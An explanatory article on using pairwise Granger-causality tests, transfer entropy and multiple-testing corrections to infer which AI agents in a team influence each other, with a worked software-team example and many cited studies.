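# Pairwise Granger-causality tests as a way to find which AI agents influence one another

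## Who influences whom, and what a predictive test can say about it

A pairwise Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a statistical test on two time series (quantities recorded repeatedly over time). It checks whether the past of one series improves a prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past already gives. Economists and neuroscientists have run it on every pair of series in large groups and drawn an arrow in a network for each pair that passes. Anyone with logs of AI agents that work together can do the same to try to learn which agents influence which.

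Suppose a software company sets four AI agents (programs built around a language model that choose and carry out their own steps) to work on one code base. A planner sends out instructions, a coder writes patches, a tester writes tests and a reviewer leaves comments. The log has one row per step, recording what each agent did. After a week, the operator finds that the team has spent most of its effort on the wrong part of the program, and wants to know which agents changed what the others did. The operator can't tell from the messages alone, because an agent may receive a message and then do what it would have done anyway.

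To apply a predictive test, the operator first converts the log into counts per step, such as instructions sent, lines of code changed, tests written and comments left. Each count forms one time series. A lag is the number of steps between an earlier value and a later one, so the lag between the planner's instructions at step 11 and the coder's output at step 12 is one. Most series also have some autocorrelation, meaning that they depend on their own recent past. For example, a coder in the middle of a large rewrite changes many lines at one step and probably many at the next. The test therefore starts with a prediction based on the coder's own history, then measures how much adding the planner's history improves it.

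The result is a directed graph, in which the points are agents and the arrows joining them are called edges. An edge from planner to coder is different from an edge from coder to planner, so four agents allow 12 possible edges, and N agents allow N(N − 1).

### Three graphs of the same team

An operator can draw at least three directed graphs of one team that are easy to confuse. The *exposure graph* has an edge from A to B if B could see or receive A's output. The *predictive graph* has an edge from A to B if the pair passed a predictive test. The *influence graph* has an edge from A to B if changing what A does would directly change what B does. The operator wants to know the influence graph, but can usually get only the exposure graph from message routing and file permissions, and can compute only the predictive graph from the log.

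Suppose the four agents behave as follows. The planner sends every instruction to both the coder and the tester. The coder acts on it and writes more when the planner asks for more. The tester ignores it, and writes one test for each bug report that customers file. The reviewer gets the same bug reports one step after the tester and leaves one comment on each. It also reads the coder's patches, which affect the wording of its comments but not their number. Eight of the 12 possible edges are absent from all three graphs. The remaining four come out like this:

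| Edge | Exposure | Influence | Predictive (from the counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner → coder | yes | yes | yes |
| Planner → tester | yes | no | no |
| Coder → reviewer | yes | yes | no |
| Tester → reviewer | no | no | yes |

Precision and recall measure how well a declared graph matches the true one. Precision is the share of declared edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that are declared. The predictive graph above has two edges, and only planner → coder is a true influence, so its precision is 50%. The influence graph also has two edges, and the test found one of them, so its recall is 50%.

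A false positive is an edge that the method declares but the true graph lacks. Some false positives arise by chance, when two unrelated series happen to line up during the period the log covers. The usual guard against these is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the first series' past added nothing to the prediction. An operator who accepts every pair with a p-value below 5% will accept about one in twenty of the pairs that have no predictive relation, and a stricter threshold will let through fewer. The p-value does not guard against the false edge from tester to reviewer. The tester's count at one step predicts the reviewer's count at the next because the bug reports are a common cause of both, not because the tester influences the reviewer. The p-value will therefore be tiny, and a longer log will make it smaller still.

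Neuroscientists ran into the same confusion earlier and now distinguish three kinds of connectivity. *Inferring correlations associated to causal interactions in brain signals using autoregressive models* describes anatomical connectivity as the physical wiring between neurons, which corresponds roughly to the exposure graph. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, separate functional connectivity, a statistical dependence between two neural systems, from effective connectivity, the influence that one system exerts over another. They class Granger causality as a measure of functional connectivity. It detects a dependence with a direction in time but does not specify what produced it.

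Barrett and colleagues applied Granger causality to scalp recordings of electrical activity and found that fast rhythms in the front and back of the cingulate cortex predicted one another more strongly after an anaesthetic caused loss of consciousness. Boly and colleagues studied the same loss of consciousness with explicit models of the mechanism. A model that included a source in the thalamus, which is deep in the brain and was not among the recorded series, did better than models with only the recorded cortical regions. A Granger graph of the cortical series has no node for the thalamus, so it cannot show such a source.

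### Granger's definition and the information it needs

According to Hendry and Teräsvirta's (2013) British Academy memoir, *Clive Granger*, Granger came to the idea through a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and through the cross-spectrum, a tool for comparing two series frequency by frequency. Earlier work on causality in economics had mostly dealt with systems of simultaneous equations, where the order of events in time mattered little. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, made time central and relied on one assumption, that the future cannot cause the past.

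The definition runs as follows. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and let U − Y be the same information without the series Y. Write σ²(X | U) for the variance of the error that remains when the best predictor of X uses U. Then Y causes X if

σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y),

that is, if leaving out Y's history makes the prediction of X worse even when everything else is available. If X also causes Y in this sense, there is feedback between them.

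Nobody has U. Granger called its use the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definitions and replaced it with a set D, the series that the investigator regards as relevant. As a result, he wrote, "The definition of causality is now relative to the set D." In his example, a series A drives X with a lag of one step, and two other series, Y and Z, are each a noisy reading of A's current value. An investigator who has only X and Y will find that Y causes X, and one who has only X and Z will find that Z does. Granger's answer is that neither does, because the cause is A, and adding A to the set resolves the problem. The tester and the reviewer in the software team are in this position, with the bug reports as A.

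Two other remarks in the 1969 paper apply to agents with little change. Under its definition, a series that its own past predicts exactly can have no other cause. For example, if an agent posts exactly one status line per step, a Granger test on its line count will never find an influence, even if another agent dictates every word. Also, if Y acts on X after one unit of time but the record contains only every second unit, the effect can look simultaneous, which makes its direction hard to recover.

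Researchers disagree about how much the test is worth without U. Hendry (2017) takes a strict view in *Granger Causality*. In practice, he points out, researchers add past values of one variable to a model of another and check whether they are statistically significant. He calls this a test of *empirical* Granger non-causality and writes that it "cannot possibly be viewed as revealing causality" unless the variables provably make up the whole universe. He is most critical of studies with only two variables, where a series may pass only because it is a proxy for an omitted variable that has the actual effect, and a genuine link may fail because omitted variables or bad measurement hide it. Hendry and Teräsvirta add that including more variables can reverse a conclusion in either direction.

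Others are more relaxed about it. *Network Granger Causality with Inherent Grouping Structure* (2012), a paper on networks of many series with biological uses such as gene regulation, says that true causal relationships can be inferred only under very stringent conditions, but still calls the framework a powerful tool for understanding interactions. Hendry lists ten areas of econometric modelling where the empirical test matters, including forecasting. Neither side disputes the mathematics, but they differ over how much can be missing from the recorded series before the word "causality" misleads. For a team of agents, whether it misleads depends on what was not logged.

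Granger also intended a stricter test than most users run, in which the model forecasts data that were not used to build it. Hendry and Teräsvirta report his disappointment that researchers mainly tested how well a model fitted the data they had built it from.

### From a table of tests to a graph

Running the test on every ordered pair in a group gives a table with one result per pair. The analyst then filters the table into a graph by picking a threshold and keeping an edge for each pair that passes. In *Econometric Measures of Connectedness and Systemic Risk* (2011, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2012), Billio, Getmansky and colleagues write this step as an indicator that equals 1 if institution j Granger-causes institution i and 0 otherwise. From these values they compute how dense the network is and how many edges leave or enter each institution.

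Billio and colleagues used the monthly returns of 100 institutions, made up of the 25 largest hedge funds, 25 largest banks, 25 largest broker-dealers and 25 largest insurers in each period. They tested all 9,900 ordered pairs over 36-month windows and kept the edges significant at the 5% level. In the calm years 1994–1996 this gave 583 edges, or 6% of those possible. In 1996–1998, around the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, it gave 856. The count fell to 611 in 2002–2004 and rose to 1,244, or 13%, in 2006–2008. By then the network was also lopsided, with 142 edges from banks to hedge funds (23% of those possible) but only 31 from hedge funds to banks (5%). They suggest as one explanation that banks lend to the other institutions and so affect them more than those institutions affect banks.

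A 5% threshold applied to 9,900 unrelated pairs should pass about 495 of them by chance. In simulations with no causal relations, the share of edges stayed below 5.5%, or about 545 edges, in 95 runs out of 100. The 583 edges of 1994–1996 barely exceed that, and the graph doesn't show which of them arose by chance. The 31 edges from hedge funds to banks are almost exactly what a 5% threshold would pass among 625 unrelated pairs. But chance does not plausibly account for the 1,244 edges of 2006–2008.

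A common cause might explain the pattern, so Billio and colleagues removed the part of each return that moved with the S&P 500 stock index and ran the tests again. The pattern remained, and it also survived adjustment for inflation, industrial production and several other factors. This makes those common causes a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out ones they did not measure. Nobody has an independent record of which institution influenced which, so nobody can compute the graph's precision or recall. This is a smaller problem for their main claim, which concerns the density of the whole network, because a steady rate of false edges does limited harm there. It is a bigger problem for the operator of a software team, who wants to know about particular edges and may retrain or remove an agent because of one.

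The choice of test can also change the resulting graph considerably. Mazzarisi, Zaoli and colleagues (2020), in *Tail Granger Causalities and Where to Find Them*, studied whether extreme price falls in one US stock help predict extreme falls in another. An established test linked almost every pair of stocks, while their own test gave a much sparser graph. Only the sparser graph showed a sharp change in the links between financial firms and other stocks around the crisis of 2007–2008. In simulations, the established test produced too many edges when the series were autocorrelated, so the sparser graph is probably closer to the truth, but again there is no record of the true links to check it against.

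An operator with a log and a table of p-values faces two questions. The first is whether a graph built by filtering pairwise test results matches the true graph in systems where researchers know it, because they built the system or mapped it by other means. The second is whether the logs of AI agents meet the conditions required for such a match, since the agents may share a model, a prompt and a task that the log doesn't record.

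## The pairwise test, step by step

To test the planner and the coder for edges, call the planner's series X and the coder's series Y. The operator then goes through five steps:

1. Choose the number of lags, m, which is how many past steps the predictions may use.
2. Predict Y from its own last m values.
3. Predict Y again from its own last m values and the last m values of X.
4. Compare the squared errors of the two predictions with an F test or a likelihood-ratio test.
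5. Swap X and Y and repeat.

### The two regressions

Step 2 fits the *restricted* regression, which uses only Y's past:

Yₜ = c + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + bₘYₜ₋ₘ + eₜ

Step 3 fits the *full* regression, which also uses X's past:

Yₜ = c′ + b′₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + b′ₘYₜ₋ₘ + a₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + aₘXₜ₋ₘ + uₜ

Yₜ is the value of Y at step t, and c and c′ are constants (intercepts). The residuals eₜ and uₜ are the parts of Yₜ that each regression does not predict. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The minimized sum is S for the restricted regression and S′ for the full one.

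S′ can never be larger than S, because setting every a to zero turns the full regression back into the restricted one. Some improvement will therefore appear even if X has nothing to do with Y. The null hypothesis is that all the a coefficients are zero, and the F statistic measures the improvement against what chance would give:

F = [(S − S′) / m] / [S′ / (n − 2m − 1)]

Here n is the number of usable observations and 2m + 1 is the number of coefficients in the full regression. The numerator is the improvement in fit per added coefficient, and the denominator is the variance of the remaining error. If X's past adds nothing, F should be near 1.

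The likelihood-ratio test uses the same two sums. If the errors are normally distributed, its statistic is n × ln(S / S′), which the analyst compares with a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues prefer this test in *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation* because common methods of choosing m also rely on likelihoods. On a long log, the two tests give nearly the same answer.

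### A worked example

Suppose the log has 200 steps and the operator uses one lag. The first step has no predecessor, which leaves 199 usable observations. Y is the coder's output in hundreds of lines and X is the number of instructions the planner sent. Least squares gives these predictions:

Restricted: Yₜ ≈ 0.8 + 0.60 Yₜ₋₁

Full: Yₜ ≈ 0.5 + 0.55 Yₜ₋₁ + 0.10 Xₜ₋₁

Take a step at which the coder changed 300 lines and the planner sent eight instructions. For the next step, the restricted regression gives 0.8 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.6, or 260 lines. The full regression gives 0.5 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.10 × 8 = 2.95, or 295 lines. If the coder then changes 310 lines, the errors are 0.50 and 0.15, and their squares are 0.25 and 0.0225. At other steps the full regression will do worse than the restricted one. Over all 199 steps, the squared errors add up to S = 120 and S′ = 112, so

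F = (120 − 112) / (112 / 196) = 14.0

The p-value is about 0.0002. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 13.7, with almost the same p-value. Both p-values are below the 5% threshold, so the operator draws an edge from planner to coder.

Next the operator swaps the roles and predicts the planner's instructions. If adding the coder's past lowers the squared error from 450 to 448, then F = 2 / (448 / 196) = 0.875 and p is about 0.35, so the operator draws no edge from coder to planner. A team of four needs 12 such tests. Statistical packages automate the work. EViews' *User's Guide* describes a menu command that runs the regressions for every pair of series in a group.

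### The log ratio as a measure of strength

The standard measure of strength, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, set it out, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two residual variances:

ln[var(e) / var(u)]

Both variances come from the same number of observations, so the log ratio in the example is ln(120 / 112) = 0.069, which corresponds to a 6.7% fall in squared error. A log ratio of zero means no improvement.

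The p-value depends on the length of the log as well as the strength of the relation, so a very small p-value may come from a weak relation and a long log. With the same log ratio of 0.069 but only 49 usable observations, F would be 3.3 and p about 0.08, so the operator would draw no edge. With 1,999 observations, F would be about 143. Even unrelated series give a log ratio slightly above zero, averaging roughly m / n, which is 0.005 here. The log ratio from coder to planner is 0.004, which is no larger than chance would produce.

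### What the result means

Over this log, adding the planner's last count improved a linear prediction of the coder's output one step ahead, and the improvement was too large to put down to chance if the test's assumptions hold. This does not establish that the planner influenced the coder, since the bug reports in the earlier example produce an equally convincing edge from tester to reviewer. Nor can the operator use it to predict what would happen if the planner sent twice as many instructions. The coefficient of 0.10 means ten more lines per extra instruction only if nothing else drives both series.

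A missing edge is also hard to interpret. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out how much a real influence can shrink in the test when the two series are correlated. Y's past carries some of the same information as X, so when the analyst drops X, the restricted regression attributes part of X's effect to Y's past. This is why the coder's own coefficient in the example rises from 0.55 to 0.60 when the planner's count is left out.

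For two series and one lag, the relation is exact:

(S − S′) / S′ = R × (1 − ρ²)

R is the size of Y's response at the next step to a typical fluctuation in X, relative to the noise in Y, and ρ is the correlation between X and Y at the same step. The figures in the worked example imply a correlation of about 0.23, which lowers the measured strength by only 5%. A correlation of 0.8 would lower it by 64%. In brain scans of ten people, divided into 80 regions, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure was on average 39.4% below the response measure. They computed the response from a fitted linear model, so it doesn't independently prove influence, and a common cause outside the model would distort both measures. For agent teams, the formula implies that the test will detect little of the planner's influence if the coder follows the planner so closely that their counts rise and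 fall together.

### Transfer entropy

The basic test checks only for linear relations. Transfer entropy, which *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced, doesn't have this restriction. It measures the information that X's past provides about Y's next value, given Y's own past.

It builds on entropy, H, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. With one lag, in the simplest form that *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives, transfer entropy is

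T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | Yₜ₋₁) − H(Yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₁)

Schreiber's general formula allows longer histories and works directly with probabilities:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(Yₜ, past Y, past X) × log[p(Yₜ | past Y, past X) / p(Yₜ | past Y)]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. If X's past never changes the probabilities for Y's next value, every logarithm is zero, so T is zero.

This has the same structure as the Granger test, with uncertainty in place of squared error. Barnett and colleagues proved that for Gaussian variables (those that follow the bell curve, jointly as well as singly) transfer entropy is exactly half the log ratio. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), so its entropy depends only on its variance. When the series are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction of Yₜ is linear, and the uncertainty that remains is Gaussian too, with the residual variance of the regression.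 Putting the two residual variances into the formula for T gives

T(X→Y) = ½ ln[2πe var(e)] − ½ ln[2πe var(u)] = ½ ln[var(e) / var(u)]

In the worked example, the transfer entropy is 0.034 nats, or 0.050 bits, which is how much knowing the planner's last count reduces uncertainty about the coder's next one. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out that for such data the linear regressions already capture all of the transfer entropy, so a nonlinear method would find nothing more.

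When the data are not Gaussian, the log ratio can be zero even though the transfer entropy is not. Suppose the planner sends two, four or six instructions at random, each equally often. The coder changes 100 lines after four instructions. It changes 300 after six because there is a lot to do, and also 300 after two because it fills in the missing plan itself. The best straight line through these points is flat, so in a long log the log ratio is zero. But the planner's count completely determines the coder's output, so the transfer entropy is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty in that output. Barnett and colleagues note that a non-zero log ratio still implies a non-zero transfer entropy, even for non-Gaussian data.

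Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a chain of 100 simulated series in which each one drove only the next. Each followed a simple chaotic rule, and Schreiber recorded only whether its value was above or below one half. Transfer entropy was positive in the direction of influence and zero in the reverse direction. Time-delayed mutual information, an older measure that ignores the receiving series' own past, was zero in both directions. In recordings of a sleeping patient with breathing problems, transfer entropy was stronger from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate. Schreiber cautioned that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger, so allowing for nonlinear relations doesn't rule out common causes.

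Estimating transfer entropy directly takes much more data than the linear test. With one lag, the linear test estimates three coefficients, while the direct method has to estimate how often each combination of Yₜ, Yₜ₋₁ and Xₜ₋₁ occurs. If the operator sorts each count into ten bins, there are 1,000 combinations, and a log of 200 steps leaves at least 800 of them empty. With two lags of each series, there are 100,000 combinations. Schreiber used 10,000 to 100,000 steps per simulated series. Cattafesta and colleagues used ten million, and their binned estimates still differed from the theoretical values when the series were very strongly autocorrelated.

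According to Barnett and colleagues, simple binned estimates of transfer entropy often fail to converge to the right value. Better estimators exist but make assumptions of their own. Barnett and colleagues also knew of no general formula for how the estimate varies by chance, which makes significance hard to judge. Some researchers avoid these difficulties by assuming that the data are Gaussian. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* (Novelli and Lizier, 2021) does this in most of its simulations so that the results carry over to Granger causality. Transfer entropy computed this way is equivalent to a linear Granger measure, so it will miss the planner's effect in the example with two, four or six instructions.

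Another option is to still compare two predictions but make them with neural networks instead of regressions, because neural networks can learn nonlinear relations. *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality* (2025) finds that simply putting neural-network predictions into the test fails to control false positives, especially as the sample grows, and proposes a corrected test.

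### What the test assumes

The basic linear test depends on four assumptions about the series.

| Assumption | What goes wrong when it fails |
|---|---|
| Stationarity: the mean, the variance and the relations between steps stay the same throughout the log | Two series that merely drift upwards together can appear to predict each other. |
| Adequate lags: m covers the delays that matter | The test misses influence that takes longer than m steps, and X's past can stand in for the missing part of Y's own past and create a false edge. |
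| No influence faster than one time step | An effect within a single step looks like a correlation without a direction, so the test may miss it. |
| A linear relation | A relation that falls and then rises, like the coder's response to two, four or six instructions, can leave no trace in the coefficients. |

*Salesforce CausalAI Library* (2023), which documents a software package for causal analysis, also lists the absence of hidden common causes as a condition. That condition matters for interpreting an edge as influence, but the prediction can improve without it. The usual p-values also require residuals that are independent from step to step and have constant variance. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) showed in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* that autocorrelation can badly distort these p-values.

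Analysts usually check stationarity first. *Linking Actor Behavior to Process Performance Over Time* (2025), a study of event logs from organisations, used the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a standard check for series that wander without returning to a fixed level. Where a series failed, the researchers differenced it, replacing each value with its change since the previous step. An operator who differences the software team's log will be testing whether *changes* in the planner's instructions predict *changes* in the coder's output, and will need to describe the edge that way.

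*High-Dimensional Granger Causality for Climatic Attribution* (2023) avoids differencing by adding a few extra lags to the regressions to absorb the drift. It leaves the coefficients of these lags out of the test. The procedure fails if m is too small, because the regression then needs the extra lags to model ordinary behaviour.

Logs already summarised, for example into one row per hour, are especially prone to the apparently simultaneous effects that Granger described. The econometrician John Geweke proposed a measure of these effects, which *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) sets out. For two series it reduces to −ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the residuals of the two full regressions, one predicting Y and one predicting X. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.29, four times the log ratio in the worked example.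 A value like that would mean that a lot is happening within single steps, though it could be influence in either direction or a common cause. The best remedy is a log with shorter time steps, if one exists.

### Choosing the number of lags

The worked example assumed one lag (m = 1). In practice, the choice of m can determine whether an edge appears. The test misses slow effects if m is too small, and uses data to estimate coefficients that are zero if m is too large.

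The most common approach is an information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and charges for each coefficient. The analyst fits the full regression for each candidate m, on the same observations, and picks the m with the lowest score. With k coefficients and a maximum likelihood L, the three common criteria are:

- Akaike (AIC): 2k − 2 ln L
- Hannan–Quinn (HQIC): 2k ln(ln n) − 2 ln L
- Bayesian (BIC): k ln n − 2 ln L

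A second lag adds two coefficients, one for each series. In the worked example, the second lag would improve AIC if it lowered the squared error from 112 to below about 109.8. The threshold is about 108.3 for HQIC and about 106.2 for BIC, so selecting by BIC tends to give fewer lags.

A different approach is to start from a maximum lag, M, and test at each stage whether dropping the longest remaining lag makes the fit significantly worse. The analyst stops when it does. Each stage is another chance to stop too early by chance, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of stages. With 21 stages and a 1% threshold at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. With a 5% threshold it is about 66%.

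An operator who runs the Granger test with one lag, two lags and so on up to ten, then reports the smallest p-value, understates the chance of a false positive. If the ten tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 40% of the time. Tests on the same log overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower than 40%, but still above the 5% that the operator would report. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) takes the best of only three lags and still treats the result as a screening statistic. It recommends a joint test over all lags or a correction when the p-value has to be accurate. The R package *grangersearch* (2026) makes the search very easy, with a function that runs the test at several lag numbers and plots the p-values. An analyst can use the plot to check that an edge doesn't depend on one particular number of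 lags, but could also use it to pick a number that produces an edge.

Bruns and Stern (2019), in *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, simulated the whole process, including researchers who publish only models with significant results. They found that the problem can arise without bad intent. When there are few observations per coefficient, information criteria tend to choose too many lags, and models with too many lags tend to produce false positives. This is probably because the extra lags are chosen in samples where they happen to fit well, and the Granger test then uses the same samples. They also examined the large literature that tests whether energy use and economic output predict each other. They found signs that false positives may be common there, and no evidence of a genuine relation as that literature tests it.

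Sylvester and colleagues argue that the usual lag-selection criteria are unsuitable because they measure how well the whole regression fits Y, while the analyst wants to know about X. They propose two alternatives. Their minimum p-value method deliberately chooses the number of lags with the smallest Granger p-value. Their sequential method keeps M lags of Y in every regression and removes lags of X one at a time, starting with the longest, until removing one makes the fit significantly worse.

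They tested both methods on simulated series of 1,000 points, in which 24 driving series affected 18 others after a delay of 7 to 21 steps. With little noise, AIC found the delay about as well as the new methods. With the most noise, AIC was off by an average of 9.7 steps, BIC by 12.6, the minimum p-value method by 2.2, and the sequential method by 0.5 on the pairs it detected. The average delay was 14 steps, so BIC was mostly choosing one or two lags. This makes sense because BIC penalizes every added lag, and a model must include 13 useless lags to reach a delay of 14. However, each simulated pair had a single delay, which suits methods that look for one. The results may not hold for an agent that responds to an instruction over several steps.

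Finding the right delay is also easier than finding the right edges. The sequential method had a false positive rate of about 19% at every noise level, as the arithmetic for 21 stages predicts. Only 72 of the 432 possible pairs had a real relation, so about half of the edges it found were false. To bring the overall false positive rate down to 5%, each stage would need a threshold of about 0.24%. For the minimum p-value method, Sylvester and colleagues say that correcting for multiple tests is unnecessary because it would not change which lag has the lowest p-value. That is true for choosing a lag, but it doesn't make the chosen p-value a valid test of whether an edge exists. They acknowledge that the method has no predictable control of false positives.

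*Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) runs sequential lag tests at several thresholds, then keeps the threshold whose number of lags gives the best forecasts over a recent validation period. It repeats this choice over time, so the number of lags can change. This is closer to the out-of-sample forecasting that Granger wanted, and would suit agents whose reaction times change during a project.

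These studies disagree about whether too many or too few lags is worse. Bruns and Stern worry about too many. *Graphical identification of structural vector autoregressions through lag exclusions* (2026), which fits all the series in one model, finds too few far more harmful. In one of its simulations, with 500 observations and a weak effect at the third lag, BIC chose too few lags in every run and the number of wrong links nearly tripled. The length of the log probably explains much of the difference. A few unnecessary lags do little harm with hundreds of observations per coefficient, but a lot with five. It also matters whether the analyst fixed the number of lags in advance or chose it using the data.

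The software team's simplest defence is to fix m before running any Granger test. EViews advises choosing a length that matches the longest time over which one series could plausibly help predict the other, and using more lags rather than fewer. If the coder normally acts on an instruction within three steps, the operator might use four lags, run one joint test per pair, and report whether the edges remain significant with three and five. An operator who doesn't know the delay can choose m on one half of the log and run the test on the other. In the worked example, halving the log would cut F from 14.0 to about 6.9 and raise the p-value to about 0.01 if the log ratio stayed the same.

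## False positives when every pair is tested

Testing every ordered pair takes 12 tests for four agents and 2,450 for fifty. With fifty agents, false edges can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 100 of the 2,450 pairs have a real predictive relation and that each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a relation that exists. At a 5% significance threshold, the tests detect about 80 of the real relations but also flag 5% of the other 2,350 pairs, or about 118, so roughly 60% of the edges in the graph are false.

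The share of false edges rises with team size, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, while the number of real edges may grow only in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent's series helps predict two others, testing a team of ten finds about 16 real edges and produces three or four false ones, so 18% of the edges in the graph are false. For a team of 200, the graph has 320 real edges and 1,970 false ones, so 86% are false.

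In these calculations, a false positive is an edge between two series that have no predictive relation. Correcting for the number of tests will not remove an edge that comes from a common cause, like the one from tester to reviewer, because the predictive relation is real.

In *Network inference — with confidence — from multivariate time series*, Kramer, Eden and colleagues (2009) objected to the common habit of choosing a threshold by judgement and presenting the graph without an error rate. They proposed measuring how strongly each pair is coupled, turning each measurement into a p-value, and setting the threshold to give the graph a stated rate of false edges.

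### Avoiding any false edge

The family-wise error rate is the probability that the graph contains at least one false edge. With 2,350 unrelated pairs, independent tests and a 5% threshold, it is practically 100%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 2,450, or about 0.00002. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive among the 2,350 unrelated pairs is at most 2,350 × 0.00002, just under 5%. This bound holds even if the tests depend on one another. The Šidák correction assumes they are independent, but this raises the threshold only from 0.0000204 to 0.0000209.

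The Bonferroni correction also causes the tests to miss many real edges. For a one-lag test on a long log, an edge with 80% power at the 5% threshold has only about 7% power at the Bonferroni threshold. The operator of fifty agents would find about seven of the 100 real edges and almost certainly no false ones. Restoring 80% power would take a log about 3.3 times as long.

The correction also makes each edge's significance depend on how many other agents the operator tests. In the software team, the edge from planner to coder had a p-value of about 0.0002, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 for 12 tests. If the same two agents produced the same counts in a team of fifty, the edge would fail the stricter threshold.

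### Limiting the share of false edges

The false discovery rate is the expected share of declared edges that are false, counted as zero when no edges are declared. It is never larger than the family-wise error rate, so controlling it is easier and misses fewer real edges. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995.

The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, equal to its rank times the target rate divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, then keeps every pair up to that rank. With ten tests and a 5% target, each limit is the rank times 0.005:

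| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.050 | no |

The fifth-smallest p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure keeps the five edges with the smallest p-values. This includes the fourth, even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit. A Bonferroni correction would keep two edges, and an uncorrected 5% threshold would keep six.

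The limits come from estimating what share of the kept pairs is false. If all ten pairs were unrelated, 0.25 of them on average would have p-values below 0.025. The procedure keeps five pairs at that threshold, so at most about 0.25 / 5, or 5%, of them should be false. When many pairs have small p-values, the procedure can use a looser threshold because the false edges make up a smaller share of the pairs it keeps.

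The table below compares the methods for the team of fifty, assuming independent tests and 100 equally strong real edges, each with an 80% chance of detection before correction.

| Method | Approximate p-value needed | Real edges found | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% threshold | 0.05 | 80 | 118 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 20% target | 0.005 | 50 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% target | 0.0016 | 36 | 4 |
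| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% target | 0.0006 | 26 | 1 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.00002 | 7 | 0.05 |

An operator who plans to check each edge by experiment might accept a 20% target, since a false edge wastes only one experiment. Even a 5% target may be too loose for an operator who plans to retrain an agent based on a single edge, because the target applies to the whole graph. An edge that barely passes is more likely to be false than one with a tiny p-value. In this example, an edge right at the threshold for the 5% target has about a 13% chance of being false.

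The procedure is now common in many kinds of Granger studies. *Causality-informed dynamic mode decomposition for unsteady flow analysis* (2026) applies it to every ordered pair of the variables that summarise the flow. Alexandre and Finc (2026), in *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, apply it to all ordered pairs of signals in a recording of the brain, heart and breathing. They add that their 5% target is approximate because tests on the same recording are dependent.

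### Tests that share series

The tests from planner to coder and from planner to tester both use the planner's series, so an unusual run of high values in that series affects both results. In a team of fifty agents, each test shares at least one series with 193 of the other 2,449 tests. An event that affects many agents at once, such as a server outage, can make the results of tests correlated even when they have no series in common.

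Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a low p-value for one unrelated pair tends to come with low p-values elsewhere. Granger tests are not guaranteed to have this property. A one-lag test is two-sided, since it treats positive and negative coefficients alike, and two-sided tests can violate the property.

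For any other dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved a weaker bound, which *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) sets out. The false discovery rate can exceed the target by a factor of at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M,

where M is the number of tests. For 2,450 tests the sum is about 8.4, so a 5% target could in the worst case mean a rate of about 40%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version of the procedure removes this risk by dividing the target by the same sum. The operator would run the ordinary procedure with a target of 0.6% instead of 5%.

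*Dependence correction of multiple tests with applications to sparsity* (2019) describes a substantial loss of power from the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, especially with many tests. In the team of fifty, it would find only six or seven of the 100 real edges, which is no better than Bonferroni. When it selects k edges, its threshold is k / 8.4 times the Bonferroni threshold, so it is looser only if it selects at least nine. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence between the tests, and it gives the stronger family-wise guarantee. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction makes more sense for a graph with many strong edges. *Density-valued VAR Models with Latent Factors* (2026) uses it to select the edges of a Granger network after removing movements common to all the series.

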